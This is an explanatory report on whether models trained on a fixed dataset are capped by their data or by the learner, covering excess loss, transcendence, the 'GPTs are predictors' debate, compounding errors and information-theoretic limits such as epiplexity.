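# What limits a model trained on a fixed dataset: the data or the model

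## What is in dispute, and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict text. During training it predicts what comes next at each point in a large body of writing, and adjusts its internal numbers (its parameters) to give the actual continuation a higher probability. Programs of the same kind learn from chess games, computer code and the movements of robots. If the data stays the same, improvement has to stop somewhere, and researchers disagree about where. Some think the limit is the best performance in the data, so a model that learns from the games of club players will play at most as well as the strongest of them. Others think the limit is whatever all the records together imply about how one thing depends on another.

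This report calls these answers the best-demonstrator view and the conditional-structure view. A demonstrator is a person or program whose behaviour the data record. A trajectory is one recorded sequence of that behaviour, such as a game, a text or a robot's run. Suppose a dataset holds the routes of a hundred people who crossed a town, and none of them took the shortest route. On the best-demonstrator view, a model trained on those routes can't find a shorter route than the best one in the data. On the conditional-structure view, the routes together show which streets connect, which may be enough to work out a shorter route that nobody took. The conditional-structure view allows that this inference may be hard and that a street nobody used stays unknown.

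The argument for the best-demonstrator view is that training rewards a model only for matching its data, so one might expect the model at best to equal the experts it imitates. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) states this expectation before arguing against it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, granted in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this is how things look on the surface, but replied that one could ask a good enough predictor what a person of great insight and ability would do. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is over whether the answer would be any good if no such person had written any of the training text.

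Silver and Sutton (2025) take a position in between in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They write that imitating humans, on its own, "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important topics. They set the ceiling at what humans as a group currently understand, and place new theorems and scientific breakthroughs beyond it. A model could therefore outdo every individual author by knowing what all of them knew and still remain under the ceiling. In their example, an agent that learned from human thought of 300 years ago might have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, but going further took experiments. On the conditional-structure view, that agent's limit depends on whether the observations on record 300 years ago already narrowed down the later physics, however people interpreted them at the time. For quantum mechanics they probably did not, since nobody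 had yet made most of the relevant measurements.

### What gives out first, and how high the limit lies

Arguments about limits often mix two questions. The first is whether a model stops improving because it has learned all it can from the data, or because it is too small or its training too crude to learn the rest. The second is how high the data's own limit is, assuming some model could reach it. Answering one question settles little about the other. A model that performs poorly may be far below a very high limit, or it may have learned everything from a dataset that had little in it. If a larger model does better on the same text, the smaller one had not reached the limit, but we still don't know how high the limit is. The best-demonstrator and conditional-structure views are both claims about how high the data's limit is.

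Forecasters of AI progress have a practical reason to keep the questions separate. Developers can add computing power much faster than people can write new text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites annual growth by a factor of 4 for the computation used in pre-training (the initial, text-predicting phase) and 1.03 for web text. If the model's limit is reached first, developers can still use the extra computation to get better models from existing text. If the data's limit is reached first, and is near the level of the best human authors, progress from prediction alone ends near that level.

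### Prediction, entropy and excess loss

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows. The surprise of an outcome is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Surprise is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2, so an outcome with probability one half has one bit of surprise and a certain outcome has none. A model's loss, or cross-entropy, is its average surprise at the next item of unseen data.

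Suppose a bent coin lands heads nine times in ten, and a model gives heads a probability of 0.7 and tails 0.3. The model's surprise is 0.515 bits for heads and 1.737 bits for tails, so its average surprise is 0.9 × 0.515 + 0.1 × 1.737 = 0.637 bits per throw. A model with the true odds would still average 0.469 bits, because tails turns up one time in ten and earlier throws don't help predict when. Those 0.469 bits are the entropy of the coin. The remaining 0.168 bits are the excess loss, which a better predictor could remove.

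In symbols, the cross-entropy is H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q), where p stands for the true odds and q for the model's. H(p) is the entropy, and D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the excess loss, which is never negative. *Scaling Efficient LLMs* (2024) notes that the entropy of the language is constant, so training can lower the loss only by reducing the divergence. Both parts are easy to compute for the coin, but they have to be estimated for text because nobody knows the true odds.

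The entropy also depends on the context length, which is the amount of preceding text available to the predictor. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) defines the lowest possible loss separately for each context length and treats it as a property of the language, not of the model. For example, the murderer's name is less surprising to someone who has read the whole detective story than to someone who has read only the last page. A longer context can therefore reduce the lowest possible loss on the same documents.

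### Where excess loss comes from

*The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2007) divides the excess into three parts. Approximation error is the loss that remains because the model class, the set of functions a given architecture and size can represent, does not contain the ideal predictor. Estimation error arises because training has only a finite sample, and the function that fits the sample best is usually not the one that fits the source best. Optimisation error is the further loss from stopping training before it has found the best fit to the sample.

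The coin example illustrates all of them at once if the model class contains only predictors that give heads a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, the sample is ten throws with seven heads, and training starts from even odds and stops a little early.

| Predictor | Probability of heads | Loss (bits) | Added loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True odds | 0.90 | 0.469 | none: this is the entropy |
| Best in the model class | 0.80 | 0.522 | 0.053 (approximation) |
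| Best fit to the ten throws | 0.70 | 0.637 | 0.115 (estimation) |
| Where training stopped | 0.65 | 0.711 | 0.074 (optimisation) |

More throws would shrink the 0.115, a richer model class would remove the 0.053, and longer training would remove the 0.074. But reducing one error can increase another. A richer class can come closer to the truth, but more has to be estimated from the same sample, so approximation error falls while estimation error rises.

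Which part of the error dominates depends on whether examples or computing time is scarce. Bottou and Bousquet argue that when examples are scarce and computing time is plentiful, optimisation error can be reduced almost to zero, leaving approximation and estimation error. When time is scarce, a rough fit to many examples can be better than a precise fit to a few. They call the case with scarce examples small-scale learning, a definition that includes training a model on all the text in the world with no limit on time.

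The division is still in use. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) organises a long review of the theory around it, although there the terms add up to an upper bound on the excess loss, not its exact size. Two of the three approaches it reviews assume the optimisation error is zero, and only one also analyses the training algorithm.

Formulas fitted to the losses of real language models have fewer terms. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) writes the loss as E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the entropy, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The form goes back to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), and it has no separate term for too little training. Every run behind the 2022 analysis made less than one full pass over its data, so a model that received more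 tokens also received more training. The D term covers both effects, so researchers cannot use this kind of fit to distinguish a shortage of data from a shortage of training.

### Why the training procedure counts with the model

The coin also shows where the division is misleading. Suppose training had started at 0.8 and stopped at 0.75, on its way to the best fit at 0.7. The loss would be 0.574 bits, lower than the 0.637 of the exact fit. Stopping early helped because the sample was unlucky and the starting point happened to be nearer the true probability than the best fit was. The optimisation error is therefore negative. This effect is hard to ignore in a large neural network, whose parameters can outnumber its data. Many functions then fit the sample about equally well, and the training procedure determines which one the network learns.

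For this reason, the data should be weighed against the whole learner, meaning the model class, the optimiser, the regularisation (any pressure towards simpler solutions), the number of passes over the data and any averaging of models. Kim and colleagues measured how much the training procedure can matter, using a fixed dataset of 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on computation. Under the standard recipe, too many passes or too many parameters eventually raised the loss on unseen text, and a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one. The team then tuned the learning rate, the number of passes and the weight decay (a penalty that pulls parameters towards zero) for each model size. The largest models needed over 30 times the usual weight decay. With these settings, loss fell steadily as models grew.

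A curve fitted through four model sizes levels off at a loss of 3.43 as the number of parameters grows without limit. This predicted end point is called the asymptote of the training recipe. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models of 300 million parameters each gave a lower asymptote, 3.34, and retuning the individual models for averaging lowered it to 3.27. These values are extrapolations from small experiments, but the team found that the estimates for the regularised recipe varied by at most 0.02 between repeated runs, well under the gaps between recipes. Every recipe used the same 200 million tokens, so 3.43 was not the limit of the data, although the first curve alone gave good reason to think it was.

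Kim and colleagues define their objective as the lowest loss that a training routine can reach on D tokens when every other setting can vary. That minimum is specific to the routine, and a new routine can lower it. Defining the limit of the data as the lowest loss over all possible routines is meaningful only if the set of routines is restricted, because a routine with the coin's true odds built in would reach the entropy without using any throws. Any claim about what a dataset "contains" therefore depends on an assumption about what is already built into the learner.

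### Ceilings on loss, on sampled skill and on elicited skill

How well a model predicts and how well it performs a task can have different ceilings. For example, a chess player in a certain position might find the winning move nine times in ten and otherwise blunder. A model with no excess loss gives the winning move a probability of exactly 0.9, and no predictor can achieve a lower loss.

The model's play depends on how one picks moves from those probabilities. Sampling in proportion to them reproduces the blunder one time in ten. Low-temperature sampling, which mostly picks the outputs with the highest probability, finds the winning move almost every time. The model and its loss are the same in both cases. Low-temperature sampling helps here only because the player is usually right. If the player blundered nine times in ten, it would reproduce the blunder almost every time.

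Zhang and colleagues use the word transcendence for a model that scores higher on a task than every demonstrator in its training data. They prove that an ideal learner with unlimited data never achieves it under proportional sampling. Such a learner reproduces the average of its demonstrators, so its expected score is the average of theirs. If two players score 60 and 80, the model's expected score is 70. This proves the best-demonstrator view, but only in a narrow setting where every demonstrator is equally likely to answer every question. Where people write mostly about what they know, the average on each subject gives more weight to its experts, and a model can draw on the experts in every subject. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) calls this skill selection, and distinguishes it from cancelling uncorrelated errors and from combining several experts' knowledge.

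The last ceiling is the skill that people can get out of a model by prompting, choosing how to sample, or doing a little extra training, which is called elicitation. Elicitation matters most for a base model, which is a language model trained only to predict text. A base model continues a text in the way that such texts usually go on, so if the text is a school essay full of mistakes, the best prediction contains more mistakes. A poor result may then reflect the prompt rather than what the model could do. Sutskever's proposal to ask for the answer of a wiser person is about elicitation, and it can succeed or fail without any change in the model's loss. Testers cannot rule out that a better prompt exists, so any measured score is a lower bound on this ceiling. Extra training is harder to classify, because a few examples that show the format of an answer fit the idea of elicitation, but thousands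 of worked solutions would be new data.

### What counts as a fixed dataset

A fixed dataset is a finite body of data that receives nothing new from the world during training. Repeated passes over the same text fit this definition, and so does training on a model's own output when no outside information guides which outputs are used. Kim and colleagues, for example, trained a single model of 300 million parameters to match the predictions of eight others, and it kept 83% of the improvement from averaging those predictions. Everything in that procedure derived from the original 200 million tokens.

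Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, can go beyond a fixed dataset when the rewards come from an outside checker. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians. According to Silver and Sutton, it then generated a hundred million more through continual interaction with a formal proving system. Each time that system accepted or rejected an attempt, AlphaProof received feedback that was not in the human proofs. Its success is good evidence that such feedback is valuable, but not evidence about how far a model could have gone by learning only to predict the original hundred thousand proofs.

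The same caution applies to language models trained with reinforcement learning after their training on text. Some of their skill may have already been in the base model and only needed to be elicited, and some may have come from the rewards. We can't tell from the finished system's high score how much came from each.

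## Arguments that predicting text demands more than its authors' skill, and the objections

The best-demonstrator view assumes that matching people takes only the abilities those people had. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, disputes this in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), an online post about OpenAI's GPT language models. He argues that predicting each next word of all the text on the internet can take more intelligence than the smartest person who wrote any of it had.

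### Writing a text and predicting it

Yudkowsky argues that a predictor may need to be more capable than whatever produced the text. His simplest example is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. To produce the line "8633, 89, 97", the writer chose two primes and multiplied them, which takes a minute with a pencil. A predictor that has seen only 8633 has to find a factor, and by the schoolbook method that can mean trying all 24 primes up to 89. The difference in difficulty grows quickly with the size of the primes, and Yudkowsky grants that a GPT won't succeed with large ones. Predicting is also harder than writing when a list gives each message after its hash, a scrambled code computed from the message. Anyone can compute the hash from the message, but a predictor would have to break the hashing scheme to recover the message.

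Many texts also report things their authors never worked out, such as experimental results in a scientific paper or the day's events in a news story. A model predicting these texts has to forecast outcomes that the author only had to write down. Yudkowsky borrows Sutskever's remark that learning to predict text means learning to predict the causal processes of which the text is a shadow. Prediction is also harder because the model has a fixed number of computing steps for each token, while an author may spend days on a passage.

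People make mistakes without trying, but predicting which mistake someone will make takes detailed knowledge of that person. An actress who correctly guesses a person's blunders and acts them out on stage need not be as error-prone as that person.

Finally, Yudkowsky imagines asking someone to make up words and hearing "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". Saying this takes no skill. A mind that hears the first three words, and perhaps knows the speaker's whole social media history, might give "mongo" a probability of 20%. Its surprise at the word would then be 2.3 bits, compared with 19.9 bits for a listener who considered a million invented words equally likely. Yudkowsky calls it a "naked mathematical truth" that the task GPTs are trained on is harder than being a human.

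### The narrow conclusion

That last claim drew most of the criticism. In the comments, Yudkowsky defended a more modest claim, that being an actual human is not enough to solve a GPT's task. A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* accused him of a motte-and-bailey, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a safer one when challenged. Another commenter described the safer claim as saying that the text-prediction objective keeps rewarding greater ability after a model reaches human level.

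This version follows from the definition of excess loss. Suppose a model predicts the list of primes as well as a clever person could at reading speed. When the primes are large, it will have a high loss on nearly every first factor. But the product determines the factors, apart from their order, so almost all of that loss is excess loss rather than entropy, and a model that could factor would have less of it.

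The made-up word is a weaker example. If the speaker's choice depended on passing states of mind that didn't affect anything he wrote, most of the surprise at "mongo" is entropy, and no predictor with the same information could remove it. The 20% figure depends on his history containing the necessary clues.

Still, the safe version contradicts a view some people hold. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post described talking with skilled Google engineers who thought that even enormous neural networks could not exceed human level, because the internet is human-level. The commenter said the engineers changed their minds when they heard the hash example.

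### Whether training can produce what it rewards

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, wrote the longest critical comment on Yudkowsky's post. He accepts that predicting the internet does not imply a cap at human intelligence, but he rejects the comparison between the model's task and being human, because human brains also predict what their senses will report, and that task has no upper limit either. For example, a friend of his analysed Large Hadron Collider data for the paper on the detection of the Higgs particle, which required a model that could predict the outcomes of a vast number of particle collisions. Kulveit argues that, with unlimited resources, predicting one's senses and predicting the internet are about equally hard, because both amount to understanding everything in the observable universe that can be understood. "Harder than being human" therefore compares perfect performance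 at one task with ordinary performance at another.

Kulveit thinks the differences that matter are in the data, the architecture and the limits on computation. Knowing what an objective rewards tells us little about what a limited system will learn. People would gain a great deal from predicting lottery numbers, and some try, but nobody learns to do it. A limited system also can't model everything. Modelling a person's random slips would waste capacity, and the easiest way to predict a systematic mistake is often to reproduce the faulty reasoning behind it. This weakens the example of the actress, since a model that predicts mistakes this way has learned to reason badly in the same way as its author.

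Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, expects predictors to become much smarter than humans in the limit, but doubts that we can infer much from this about systems far below that limit. He imagines a game of rock paper scissors in which a player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move before choosing. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program that wins a third of its games does no better than chance, and the difficulty of perfect play doesn't make that impressive.

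Christiano also asked how a model gets its most useful abilities. It might forecast the end of a news story directly, or it might first write out how a person would reason about the story. If writing out the reasoning gives better forecasts, the model has learned to copy useful steps of human thought, which lead to correct conclusions for the same reasons as they do in people. He thought each method was better in some respects and that evidence would have to show how they compare overall. A model that relies on copied steps could still outdo individual authors by taking more steps or combining methods from many people, but it would be less likely to find methods that no person uses.

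The phrase "conditional structure" comes from an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. One of janus's two caveats to the idea is that some of the predictions general intelligence requires may be too hard even for a much larger version of current models. Sutskever's later remarks are consistent with this. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said another age of research would begin in 2026. Someone can believe both that text prediction rewards very high ability and that simply enlarging today's models won't achieve it.

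### What a body of text leaves open

The other caveat from janus is that the text and the part of it that a model can see at once may contain too little information to improve some necessary predictions. Suppose the colour of a chemical mixture depends on its temperature, and the reports give the colour but never the temperature. Even the best possible predictor of these reports will remain uncertain about the colour. The entropy itself is high, so thousands more reports of the same kind, a larger model or longer training won't help.

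A related difficulty is that the same text may fit many possible worlds. In the town whose walkers left records of their routes, there may be a street that nobody used. A map that shows the street open and a map that shows it blocked can predict every recorded route equally well. Both maps then have the same loss, so which one the model learns depends on what was already built into it, such as a bias toward simpler maps. Written records have many gaps of this kind. People know how to balance on a bicycle but haven't written down enough for a reader to reconstruct the skill, and there are facts that nobody has observed. A model with low loss on human writing could therefore have a picture of the world that agrees with everything on record and is wrong elsewhere.

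Neither difficulty supports the best-demonstrator view, because both concern a limit that does not depend on the record-keeper's ability. A clerk who copies instrument readings into a log may preserve the evidence for a discovery he could never have made. The internet contains many such records, including measurements, timestamps and tables of experimental results. How much a model could infer from them about unobserved parts of the world varies by subject and cannot be determined from general arguments about prediction.

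### Excellent predictions of mediocre writers

The best prediction of a mediocre writer is more mediocre writing, however much the model has learned, as with the school essay full of mistakes. A commenter called titotal made this point against Yudkowsky with a thought experiment about chess. Suppose developers train an advanced GPT on every game that humans have played without computer help. To predict the moves of Magnus Carlsen, one of the strongest players in history, the model would need a brilliant understanding of chess. But it would learn to play as humans do, and titotal expected it to lose badly to Stockfish, a chess program built to win.

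Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, replied that texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it. If game records name the winner before the moves, a user can begin a new record by stating that White wins. The model then has to continue with moves that fit this result, and Shlomi thought a good enough predictor would play at a superhuman level. As with the list of primes, the order of the text differs from the order in which things happened, so prediction requires working backwards.

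This reply is incomplete. White can win by playing well or because Black blunders, which happens often in human games. A model with no excess loss gives each explanation its correct probability, so how much the prompt improves White's play depends on how often White's good moves decided the recorded games. A user could instead ask for a game between players far stronger than any human, but then no recorded game tests the model's answer, and the training loss doesn't determine it. The model might correctly extend the pattern from weak to strong players, or it might produce moves that only look impressive. Sutskever's proposal to ask what a wiser person would do has the same weakness.

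In the end, titotal did not rule out that some future GPT would beat the best human. His remaining objection was that a GPT would be an inefficient way to do it, since programs built to win had already far surpassed human play with the computing power available in 2023.

### Errors that accumulate

Yann LeCun, for years the chief AI scientist at Meta, has a different reason for expecting a low limit. Models such as GPTs are autoregressive, meaning they generate text one token at a time and add each token to the text they continue from. In the slides for a 2024 lecture at Harvard, *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun gives each new token a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time and an answer of 1,000 tokens about once in 23,000 attempts. Reducing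 e to 0.1% raises the probability for 1,000 tokens to 37%, but it still falls toward zero as answers get longer. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" and, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, repeated in September 2025 that such models are doomed.

The same worry appeared before language models in behaviour cloning, where a program learns from recordings of an expert to choose the action the expert would choose. The recordings contain only situations the expert encountered, so after a mistake the program may face an unfamiliar one, where it is more likely to make another mistake. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that this leads to a bound on the program's shortfall relative to the expert that grows with the square of the task's length.

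The square comes from multiplying the number of chances to go wrong by the number of steps each mistake can spoil. Suppose a program errs once in 1,000 steps while it is on the expert's path, and the first error ruins every step from then on. It loses 4.9 steps on average in a task of 100 steps, and 18.8 in a task of 200, nearly four times as many. If it could return to the path immediately after each error, it would lose only 0.1 and 0.2 steps. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that accumulated error in generated text also grew quadratically with length.

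But the quadratic bound describes the worst case. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, the measure of surprise that language models minimise, and assumed that the model class contains the expert's way of acting. If the learner also uses the same parameters at every step and the total reward for a task stays within a fixed range, the number of demonstrations it needs does not depend on the task's length. When rewards accumulate at every step, the learner's shortfall in reward grows linearly with the task's length if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. If the expert's choices vary, quadratic growth is unavoidable in general, but growth becomes linear under a condition similar to recoverability, which means that a single wrong action reduces the total reward only slightly if the expert takes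 over afterwards.

Human writers vary their choices, so it matters a great deal whether errors in text are recoverable. In the team's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall against its expert did not grow with the length of the task. Small tests with language generation showed broadly the same result, though less clearly. All of these results measure how close a learner comes to its expert, not whether it could do better.

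LeCun's formula makes stronger assumptions about recovery. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra but points out that it requires a constant error rate, independent errors and no recovery from any error. He proposes comparing the formula with a model in which the text can go off track and return. If each token has a 1% chance of taking the text off track and a 10% chance of bringing it back, a long text is on track about 91% of the time, however long it gets. Miranda intends the comparison as a test for systems whose output a program checks, and has not reported results. LeCun has conceded part of the point. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he called independence a strong assumption, and Fridman asked whether the process might correct itself (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*).

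*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) collects evidence that a model can recover from its own errors. Error rates sometimes fall as a text goes on, and taking the most common of several sampled answers improves accuracy on reasoning problems. The paper argues that if errors compounded uniformly, sampling several answers would only produce several failures. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) still assumes the opposite, measuring the distance between a model's output and a reference text so that later tokens never undo an earlier error. This is reasonable when every token has to match, but it poorly describes a proof whose author points out a mistake and corrects it.

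Errors that accumulate as a model generates text come from the model's remaining inaccuracy, so they are also no evidence of a limit in the data. A model with no excess loss would have the right probabilities after every text that people might write, so its samples would follow the same distribution as human texts at any length. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) similarly treats snowballing errors as a failure that occurs while a model is running, separate from what the model can express.

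The data do matter for learning to recover from errors. Authors and editors remove most mistakes before publication, so a model sees fewer examples of people noticing and fixing an error than of finished work. Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to train over several rounds of interaction, which adds information that the original recordings lack. Today's systems can correct themselves while writing long answers, which is evidence against LeCun's formula as a general description of autoregressive models. But most were also trained with reinforcement learning, so a fixed body of human text may not be enough to teach recovery.

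### Human data as a ceiling

Silver and Sutton both work in reinforcement learning. Sutton is one of the field's founders, and Silver led the work on AlphaGo, a program that beat leading professionals at Go. They argue that imitation is limited to what humans currently understand, and that the supply of useful data is running out. They write that in mathematics, coding and science, the knowledge extracted from human data "is rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*). They expect new agents to reach superhuman ability "by learning predominantly from experience".

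Kim and colleagues got more out of a fixed dataset by improving the learner, so a shortage of new text is a separate problem from a limit on what existing text can teach. That limit depends on whether recorded measurements support conclusions that nobody has drawn, as in the example of physics 300 years ago. But a model of scientific papers also has to predict the authors' interpretations, including the mistaken ones. Even if it had worked out that a theory was false, it would minimise its loss by predicting that the theory's supporters would keep defending it. To get the better conclusion, someone has to find a prompt that makes that conclusion the likely continuation, a difficulty titotal raised about chess.

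Sutton went further in a September 2025 interview, which Patel published as *Richard Sutton*. According to a summary of the interview, he said that language models are a poor starting point for continual learning from experience because they mainly mimic human language, have no goals in the external world and lack ground truth.

Text prediction does provide some ground truth, because when a text reports an outcome, the model's forecast is checked against it. But the text doesn't show what would have happened if the model had acted itself. A collection of chess games shows what followed the moves that people chose. For a move that nobody tried, the model has to infer the consequences from other games, whereas a program that plays can try the move and observe the result. On the conditional-structure view, such inferences can make a model much more skilled than the recorded players. Sutton's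 position requires that they fail often enough, or soon enough, for direct experience to be necessary. Inference has a good chance of working in chess, where the rules are simple and the record is enormous. It is less likely to work in biology, where an untested drug may behave unlike anything on record.

Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about a billion dollars in its first funding round, according to *Learning from experience* (2026). As with AlphaProof, even a great success by the company would not show how much more a model could have learned from human text. A reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* considered the question academic by 2024, because developers were already training models on synthetic data and human feedback as well as on prediction. That describes companies' practice fairly, but it leaves open how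 much of their progress depends on the additions.

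## What can be learned in principle: information theory and limits on computation

Two results in information theory appear to prove that the training data limit what a model can learn. The first is that no predictor has a lower expected loss than the process that generated the data, because cross-entropy equals the entropy of that process plus a divergence that is never negative. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue against the conclusion that a model trained on human data cannot surpass human intelligence, though they grant that one could reasonably draw it from this result.

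As with the list of primes, matching a source's probabilities can take a calculation that the source never performed. Suppose a clerk has two bent coins, one that lands heads nine times in ten and another that lands heads one time in ten. He picks a coin at random, throws it ten times and writes down the results, which takes no knowledge of probability. A reader who has seen the first three throws, all heads, wants the lowest possible loss on the next one. By Bayes' rule, the coin that favours heads is now 729 times as likely as the other, so the probability that the next throw is heads is 0.899. By the theorem, nobody with the same evidence can beat this forecast on average, but the theorem doesn't limit the reader to what the clerk could do.

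The other result is the data-processing inequality. Let W be a fact about the world, X the data, and Y anything computed from X alone, such as a trained model. Then I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W), where mutual information, I, is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the town whose walkers left records of their routes, no amount of computation on the records can reveal whether the unused street is open.

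A learner that combines recorded streets into a shorter route does not violate the inequality, because the records already implied that route. Under mutual information, anything the data determine counts as known, even if working it out would take longer than the age of the universe. By this measure, a beginner who has read the rules of chess already knows the best move in every position. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman play without training on human games. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and a short program can describe the training method, but the trained network has tens of millions of parameters. The inequality limits which facts a model can learn from a fixed dataset, but we can infer little about skill from it, because much of skill consists of having worked out what the facts imply.

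### Why data alone do not determine predictions

Most people expect a 0 after the bits 0101010101. A learner that considered all sequences of eleven bits equally likely in advance would instead give 0 a probability of one half, because only two of those sequences begin with these ten bits, and one ends in 0 and the other in 1. It would do the same after any other ten bits, so it would never learn anything. No-free-lunch theorems show more generally that all learners do equally well on unseen cases when averaged over every possible way those cases could turn out, with equal weight on each. What a dataset implies therefore depends on the learner's prior, the weight it gives each possibility before seeing the data.

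In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior for an ideal learner with unlimited computing power. The prior weights every program that could produce the data by 2^(−length), with length in bits, so a program ten bits shorter counts about a thousand times as much. The learner averages the predictions of the programs that fit the data so far, using these weights. For the bits above, a program that repeats "01" is much shorter than one that lists ten bits and then breaks the pattern, so the learner predicts a 0.

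If a K-bit program describes the true source, this learner gives that program a weight of at least 2^(−K) in the average. It therefore gives any data at least 2^(−K) times the probability that the true source gives them. The negative base-2 logarithm of each probability is the total loss in bits, so the learner's loss exceeds the source's by at most K bits, no matter how much data there is. For a source with a 1,000-bit description, the excess loss over a million items averages at most 0.001 bits per item.

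Solomonoff induction is the purest form of the conditional-structure view, since its limit depends on the source and the amount of data, not on the skill of any recorded person. But no computer can run it, because no general method can tell which programs will ever produce the required output. Program lengths also depend on the programming language. Switching languages changes them by at most a fixed number of bits, which stops mattering as data accumulate but can determine what a finite dataset implies. In a language with a built-in command for "the unused street is blocked", the map with the blocked street is simpler. The guarantee does not help here either, because it only covers predictions about data the source goes on to produce.

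Neural networks also have a prior, built into their architecture and training. Micah Goldblum and colleagues (2023) argued that the equal weighting behind the no-free-lunch theorems is a poor match for real data, which are highly compressible. According to a counting argument in Finzi and colleagues, the chance that a program can shorten a uniformly random string by 20 bits or more is below one in a million, whereas ordinary compression software shortens text by far more. Goldblum's team also found that language models give higher probability to simpler sequences, even before training, and that networks designed for images can compress data from unrelated fields. A bias toward simplicity, shared by networks and real data, would help explain why one architecture does well in so many subjects. But that bias may still favor the wrong answer where the data leave more than one possible.

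### What a predictor with limited time cannot see

Solomonoff's learner and the observer assumed in the data-processing inequality both have unlimited time. Cryptography shows how much this assumption matters. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a random seed into a much longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. If it stretches 256 bits into a million, the Shannon entropy of the string is still at most 256 bits. A predictor with unlimited time could try every seed, identify the right one from the first few hundred bits of the string, and predict the rest perfectly.

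Finzi and colleagues prove that if secure pseudorandom generators exist, a predictor limited to polynomial time does almost no better on their output than guessing every bit. Polynomial time means that the predictor's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The proof concerns generators with ever longer seeds. The existence of secure generators depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but modern cryptography relies on them.

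Nearly all of the loss on such a string is excess loss, but no practical model can remove it if the cryptographic assumptions hold. The lowest loss that practical models can reach may therefore be above the entropy of the data, whatever their architecture or training procedure. Text contains some strings of this kind, such as passwords and encrypted messages, but they make up little of ordinary writing.

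The order of the data also matters to a predictor with limited computing time. In Shannon's theory, the total surprise is the same whether x comes before f(x) or after it. But Finzi and colleagues prove that when f is a one-way permutation, the total surprise for a polynomial-time predictor is higher if f(x) comes first. The difference grows faster than any multiple of the logarithm of the length of x.

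They tested this with an elementary cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At each step, every cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Rule 30 is one of the 256 possible rules for this update. Researchers believe it is easy to run forwards for several steps and hard to reverse. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, learned to predict eight steps of Rule 30 with no excess loss. When it had to predict the starting row from the final one, its loss stayed above the entropy.

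In another experiment, the team trained transformers to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. Rule 15 produces a periodic pattern, and the models learned it quickly. On Rule 30 they made no progress. On Rule 54, which produces complex but partly predictable patterns, the loss kept falling slowly as training compute increased. The programs that generated the three datasets were nearly identical, so the length of a generating program is a poor guide to how much a model can learn from its output.

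### Epiplexity: a measure of learnable structure

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that separates structure from noise for a given amount of computation. Consider every program P that can assign probabilities to a dataset X within a time limit T. To describe the data with P, one needs the program itself, which takes |P| bits, and then the data encoded with its probabilities, which take log 1/P(X) bits on average. The best program is the one with the smallest total:

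P* = argmin { |P| + E[log 1/P(X)] }

The length of the best program, |P*|, is the epiplexity of the data, and E[log 1/P*(X)] is their time-bounded entropy. Random bits have almost no epiplexity because a very short program, one that gives every string equal probability, describes them as well as any other. A simple repeating pattern also has almost none. Data have high epiplexity only if a longer program improves predictions enough to save more bits than its extra length adds.

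For example, suppose only three programs run within the time limit. The table gives the total description length in bits for a dataset and for another dataset, ten times as large, from the same source.

| Program | Length | Small dataset, encoded | Total | Large dataset, encoded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 | 100,000 | 100,100 |
| Moderate | 2,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 60,000 | 62,000 |
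| Detailed | 5,000 | 4,000 | 9,000 | 40,000 | 45,000 |

The moderate program is best for the small dataset, which therefore has an epiplexity of 2,000 bits. For the large dataset, the detailed program saves more bits than its extra length adds, so the epiplexity rises to 5,000 bits. A dataset's size thus limits how much structure a learner can justify extracting from it, even when a richer program would run within the time limit.

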